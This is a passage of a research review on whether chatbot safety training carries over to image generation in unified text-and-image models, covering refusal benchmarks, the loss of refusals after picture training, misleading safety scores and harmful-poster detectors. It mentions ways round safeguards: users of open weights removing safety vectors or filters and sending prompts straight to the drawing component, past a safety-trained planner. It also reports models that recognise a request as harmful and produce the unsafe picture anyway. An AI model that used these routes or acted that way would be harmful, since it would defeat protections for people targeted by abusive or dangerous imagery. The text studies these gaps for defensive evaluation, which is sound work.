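Researchers could adapt the method to lettering by pairing each offensive prompt in ToxicBench with its harmless counterpart, computing the direction from those pairs, and adding it only to the tokens of the quoted word. Qwen-Image would again be a good generator to try because it has a single encoder. But slurs vary widely in meaning and spelling, so the average difference between a slur and its harmless counterpart may be too vague to turn one legible word into another.

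Even if this worked, users of an open generator could remove the vector as easily as they can remove a filter. Developers can merge the linear version of AcT into the weights of neighbouring layers, but users of Qwen-Image and Z-Image could still run the unmodified weights, which are already public.

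## Refusals in models that both write and draw

A unified model both answers in text and generates images, so it can, at least in principle, write a refusal, unlike a language model used only as a text encoder. If safety training for text transfers to image generation at all, it should transfer in unified models.

Unified models draw in several ways. Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, represents small patches of an image with numbers from a fixed list of codes. It predicts these numbers one after another, as it does words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Show-o2 also predicts text one word after another but makes pictures by removing noise. A few models fill in words and image patches in any order and refine both over several rounds.

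If a user asks one of these models for the panda with a slur on its sign, the model could refuse in writing or draw the panda with a blank sign. A filter outside the model could also block the prompt or the finished picture, as in OpenAI's and Google's products. Of these responses, safety training for chatbots teaches only the written refusal.

A model can refuse in writing only if it can write before it draws, and often it can't. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) explains that Janus-Pro's standard image mode starts the model's reply with the marker that begins an image. Everything after that marker is part of the image, so the model can't write a refusal.

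### Training Janus-Pro to refuse in words

Aerni and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a unified model to refuse image requests, but only in text. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a rare expression, "secondary balance units". They then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet and agree to other requests. Both rounds of training changed only the language backbone, which Janus-Pro uses for both text and images.

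The trained model refused 89% of requests that mentioned feet but only 24% of those that used the rare expression, and it agreed to all the safe requests. It could still draw feet in the standard image mode, which skips the written reply, so the refusal training had changed what the model wrote without removing its ability to draw them.

This was a small demonstration with one concept, and refusal rates varied widely between the three training runs. The rare expression is also less of a problem for embedded text than for scenes, because the prompt normally contains the word to be drawn. Refusals that depend on the prompt's wording should therefore work better for embedded text, provided the model can write a refusal.

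The paper's title refers to a wider gap between what these models can draw and what they can describe. ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the details on a checklist wrong when it drew nine well-known film posters from memory, and 45% wrong when it described the same posters in text.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, studied transfer in the opposite direction, from text to pictures. They trained Janus-Pro on Welsh Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6. But the average score for how well its pictures matched Welsh prompts rose only from 10.7 to 11.1, which closed about 3% of the gap between Welsh and English prompts. The training changed weights that Janus-Pro also uses to draw, so the design allowed a larger effect.

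Learning Welsh differs from learning to refuse, and the model was trained only to continue Welsh text, not to follow Welsh instructions. But the result agrees with that of Aerni and colleagues. Sharing weights between text and images is not enough to make what a model learns from text affect its images.

### Unsafe text and unsafe pictures compared

In *UniSAFE* (March 2026), Lee, Cho and colleagues compared image and text outputs across 15 models. They started from short descriptions of unsafe elements and had Gemini 2.5 Pro place each one in an ordinary context, which gave 781 unwanted pictures and 1,226 unwanted texts. They wrote four requests for each picture, such as a plain text prompt or a series of edits, and three for each text, for a total of 6,802 cases. Three language models that accept images judged the results, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings.

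The table shows unsafe-output rates for requests made in text alone.

| Model | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

Pictures were less safe than text for every model in the table except Nexus-GEN, where the two were about equal. The gap for GPT-5 was 20 percentage points, and its unsafe rate for pictures rose further when requests involved combining several images (34.8%) or editing one over several turns (31.3%).

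Lee and colleagues also separated refusals by the model, which declines in words, from blocks by the surrounding system, which returns an error or nothing. On writing tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model, while most of Gemini's came from the system. On image tasks, both relied entirely on system blocks. GPT-5 had evidently learned to decline harmful requests, but it did not do so itself when asked to draw.

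How the researchers accessed the models might partly explain this. An interface that returns only a picture or an error can't return a written refusal, even if the model has learned to write one. OpenAI doesn't publish how GPT-5 makes images, and GPT-5 may pass the request to a separate model.

Other features of the test make the gap between text and pictures hard to interpret. The picture and text requests use different targets, drawn from different lists of harm categories, so the picture requests may have been harder to handle safely. Gemini's pictures and text also came from different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively. The four kinds of picture request are easier to compare with each other because they all use the same 781 targets.

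Show-o's low rate for text is misleading too. On questions about images, it gave no unsafe answers, and its average risk rating was 1.00. A refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so Show-o can hardly have refused anything. Its answers were probably harmless because it couldn't produce a useful harmful one.

Lee and colleagues found that the models they examined resisted sexual and disturbing content relatively well but were weaker on violence in pictures and on illegal or dangerous activities in both pictures and text. Filters may account for much of this difference. In OpenAI's tests of its September 2026 image system, the filters blocked most sexual prompts but only 16.3% of violent ones. Good results on nudity therefore don't reliably predict how a model will handle abusive or dangerous text.

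Lee and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a request as harmful and still produced the unsafe output. When they asked the models to judge their own output, most models' judgements matched those of the outside judges in only about 60% of cases.

### How a language model loses its refusals

Developers usually make a unified model by training a language model further on pictures. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, tested whether the language model's safety training survives this. Their April 2026 benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, contains 2,939 harmful requests, including 630 for text and 390 for pictures.

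Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied safely to 98.1% of the text requests. Three unified models built on it replied safely less often, at 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for BAGEL. The effect of safety training had therefore already weakened in text, before any transfer to images.

Peng and colleagues then examined the first token of each reply. Refusals tend to begin in a few standard ways, such as with an apology, so the probability of those openings is a rough measure of how ready a model is to refuse. The researchers also calculated the entropy of the first token,

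H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is close to zero when the model is nearly certain how to begin. The refusal margin compares the tokens that open refusals with the alternatives, and is positive when the refusal tokens are ahead.

| Model | Entropy | Probability of a refusal token | Refusal margin | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
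| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.942 | +7.5 | 98.1% |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.173 | −6.4 | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | 2.880 | 0.00002 | −11.9 | 51.4% |

The original model was almost certain to open with a refusal token, while BAGEL was extremely unlikely to. The researchers suggest that learning to generate varied pictures spreads the model's predictions more evenly, which weakens the strong preference that refusal depends on.

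The first token can't be the whole explanation, because BAGEL still gave safe replies about half the time. The judge also labelled only 27.3% of Qwen's replies as explicit refusals, far fewer than the 94% suggested by the first token, so the researchers' refusal tokens must open many replies that the judge did not count as refusals. Peng and colleagues did not compare the unified models with a copy of Qwen trained for just as long on text alone, so the loss could come from any long period of further training rather than from training on pictures.

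Colasurdo and colleagues provide some evidence that training a model on images can erase what it recently learned from text. After Janus-Pro had learned Welsh, they trained it to draw in an anime style. Its perplexity on Welsh rose from 9.6 to 4,634, although its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Further training on medical texts restored its ordinary English but returned its Welsh only to the level it had before any of this training. A penalty that kept the model's text output close to the original during image training protected its general abilities but did not restore its Welsh.

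A single round of picture training on the untouched model did not cause this damage, so the order of training matters. Safety training is usually one of the last steps before a language model is turned into a unified model, so it could be vulnerable in the same way. Developers could include refusals in the picture training to prevent this.

Not all unified models started with safety training. Janus-Pro was built from a base version of DeepSeek's language model, which had none. It gave safe replies 63.5% of the time, which Peng and colleagues compare with 97.8% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a safety-trained model that answers questions about images. The base version of DeepSeek-VL is a fairer comparison, and it scored 64.8%. Janus-Pro therefore shows almost no loss of safety from learning to draw.

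### When poor drawing looks like safety

The open unified models in Uni-SafeBench refused none of the picture requests. Peng and colleagues attribute this to pipelines that handle drawing separately from writing, as in Janus-Pro's image mode. Most of the pictures were still rated safe. The table compares each model's share of safe results with its score for drawing complex scenes.

| Model | Safe text | Safe pictures | Drawing score |
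|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 89.4% | 65.9% | 0.392 |
| Tar-1.5B | 87.6% | 68.7% | 0.364 |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5% | 66.2% | 0.358 |
| Harmon | 79.7% | 72.3% | 0.346 |
| Emu3 | 17.3% | 70.8% | 0.346 |
| JanusFlow | 16.2% | 76.2% | 0.318 |

JanusFlow had the safest images and the least safe text, and it was also the worst at drawing. Across the six models, safer images were associated with lower drawing scores and not with safer text, which is the opposite of what transfer of safety training from text to images would produce. A model that can't draw what the prompt describes will often fail to draw the harmful content too.

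This also explains why the benchmarks can disagree. BAGEL's pictures were less safe than its text in UniSAFE but safer in Uni-SafeBench, at 63.6% compared with 51.4%. Which kind of output looks worse depends on how hard the prompts are to draw and how harmful the requested text is.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, found the same effect when they compared five unified models with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They switched off all outside filters and generated 82,880 pictures. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the average share of unsafe pictures ranged from 30.0% to 61.3% for the unified models, compared with 28.0% and 20.0% for the diffusion models.

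The two diffusion models often failed to draw the scene at all. On 50 crude and convoluted prompts from the forum 4chan, they produced damaged pictures 80.0% and 66.0% of the time, while no unified model did so more than 4.5% of the time. The rates were similar when the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, so the offensive content was not the cause. OpenAI's Moderation API rated 99.4% of the damaged pictures from the unsafe prompts as safe.

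Some of those damaged pictures consisted mainly of lettering copied from the prompt. Leng and colleagues count this as a failure to understand the request, which is reasonable for a study of scenes. But the prompts were full of obscenities, and a picture that legibly displays one contains offensive embedded text. A test that rates such a picture as safe makes the diffusion models look safer than they are. The researchers did not report how many of the damaged pictures contained readable words.

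### Harmful information in words and layout

A picture can also carry harmful text that contains no offensive words. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon poster that teaches unsafe use of medicines. It calls this functional visual harm, meaning danger that comes from what a picture helps people do or believe rather than from what it depicts. The benchmark is the closest existing test of whether image generators apply the kind of rules that chatbots follow about dangerous information.

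FVH-Bench has 669 prompts. Each asks for a picture with one of five purposes: helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, imitating an app or website, borrowing an institution's authority, or packaging harmful content to persuade people. The prompts cover ten areas of risk, including chemical weapons, medical misinformation, fraud, and harassment. Language models drafted 750 candidates, and a prompt entered the benchmark only if at least four of five human reviewers agreed that it had a clear harmful aim and correct labels.

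Zhu and colleagues gave the prompts to 11 commercial generators. Three language models scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it fulfilled the harmful request and how usable it would be for the harmful purpose. On a sample of 300 pictures, these scores closely matched human ratings.

| Generator | Requests refused | Harm realised (1–5) | Usability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.38% | 4.93 | 4.20 |
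| GPT-Image-1.5 | 3.59% | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana | 2.69% | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.68 | 3.46 |

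On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. GPT-Image-2 refused the most, 36 out of 669, but the pictures it produced were the most harmful. Wan 2.7 Image refused only three.

These rates are surprisingly low for companies whose chatbots have had years of safety training, but they don't prove that the training failed to transfer, because Zhu and colleagues did not also ask language models for the same items as text. A chatbot might also agree to write many of these posters and notices. Asking the same company's models for each item, once as a document and once as a picture, would show how much of the problem is specific to images.

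OpenAI's own tests produced very different results. In the September system card, the older ChatGPT Images 2.0 answered 87.8% of prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing with a picture that the grader considered safe. Only 2.45% led to a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The two tests used different prompts, and the app may have stricter filters than the version that Zhu and colleagues used. The two groups may also define harm differently, so a poster that looks innocent but gives dangerous advice could pass one test and fail the other. OpenAI has since replaced this system, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

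Across the 11 models, those whose pictures matched their prompts better also produced more realised harm, and the two rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.96). When the researchers compared individual pictures and allowed for differences between prompts and generators, the quality of the text and data in a picture had the strongest link to realised harm, at 0.44. Some of this link follows from the scoring rules, under which a picture cannot get the top score if an important block of text is unreadable. The link still confirms that better lettering removes a barrier to this kind of misuse.

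Zhu and colleagues also asked five people to compare 100 of the pictures with text versions of the same content. In all five groups of content, the raters thought the pictures supported the harmful purpose more than the text did. The difference was largest for fabricated evidence and fake interfaces, which rely heavily on a convincing layout. The same words may therefore be more dangerous in a picture than rules written for text account for.

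### Detectors for harmful posters and documents

Filters would have to catch the harmful images that the generators don't refuse to make. Zhu and colleagues tested several filters on 500 harmful images from the benchmark and 200 harmless ones with similar formats, such as guides, notices and app screens.

| Detector | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
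| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate checks for each purpose | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmless pictures about as often as harmful ones, so it was no use for telling them apart here. Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful pictures when it had the prompt as well, presumably because the harmful aim is more explicit in the prompt than in the picture.

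A method that Zhu and colleagues designed for the benchmark got the best results. For each of the five purposes, a general language model checks whether the picture contains the relevant content, whether that content is substantively harmful, and whether the presentation supports the harm. It also checks for a context that makes the picture harmless, such as a warning. The method flags a picture if all three conditions hold for at least one purpose and no such context applies. It averaged 1.57 model calls per picture. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.4, it still found 80.4% of the harmful pictures.

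The method has an advantage because its checks follow the same five purposes that the researchers used to write the prompts. The harmless pictures were also easy, since they came from everyday, educational and administrative scenarios. A false-alarm rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of how the method handles borderline cases, such as a bank's leaflet showing customers what a fraudulent message looks like.

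None of the detectors in the comparison extracted the words with OCR and passed them to a text safety classifier. Doing so would directly test whether text moderation carries over to pictures. This approach should work well on posters with long, clearly printed advice, but less well on a fake receipt, where each word is harmless by itself and the design makes the image deceptive.

### Planning in words before drawing

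In some systems, a language model reasons about the request before the drawing starts. *Unified Thinker* (2026) describes an explicit version, in which one model turns the user's request into a structured plan and a separate diffusion model draws it. The training aims to improve reasoning and make the pictures more faithful, but the written plan is also a natural place to apply safety training. The planner could decline the request or put a harmless word on the panda's sign, and the diffusion model would then copy that word.

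Planning alone is unlikely to make pictures safer. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) measured how planning affected the quality of 200 pictures that required reasoning. BAGEL's score rose from 33.6 to 39.7 out of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning first, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image's rose from 59.1 to 66.5. A pipeline based on Qwen-Image's editing model did not improve significantly. If planning helps a generator follow instructions, it will also help with harmful ones, unless the planner has learned to change them.

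The planner in ChatGPT Images 2.0's thinking mode has learned to do this, and the mode's much lower rate of forbidden pictures is the best available evidence that safety training in text can make pictures safer. However, the mode also adds web searches and other tools, and OpenAI did not test a planner without the safety training, so the training may not be the only cause of the lower rate.

The benefit almost disappears once the filters are applied. With thinking mode on, 0.84% of all pictures were forbidden ones that both filters missed, compared with 0.87% with it off. The planner seems to have dealt mainly with requests that the filters would have caught anyway. A planner would matter more in an open generator, where users can remove the filters, although they could also bypass the planner by sending their prompt straight to the part that draws.

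Developers can also train a unified model to repair pictures after drawing them. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that assesses a finished picture in writing, based on a content policy, and edits it to make it safer. The training examples run over several rounds and contain the original picture, the written reasoning and the edited version. The reasoning always refers to the picture rather than to a cleaned-up prompt, so the model has to learn which visible features are unsafe.

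This safety training targets the image and uses text only as an intermediate step. It would suit embedded text well, because an editor that can read the sign could replace one word and leave the panda unchanged. It would also catch words that the generator added without being asked. This would require training examples that include offensive lettering as well as unsafe scenes.
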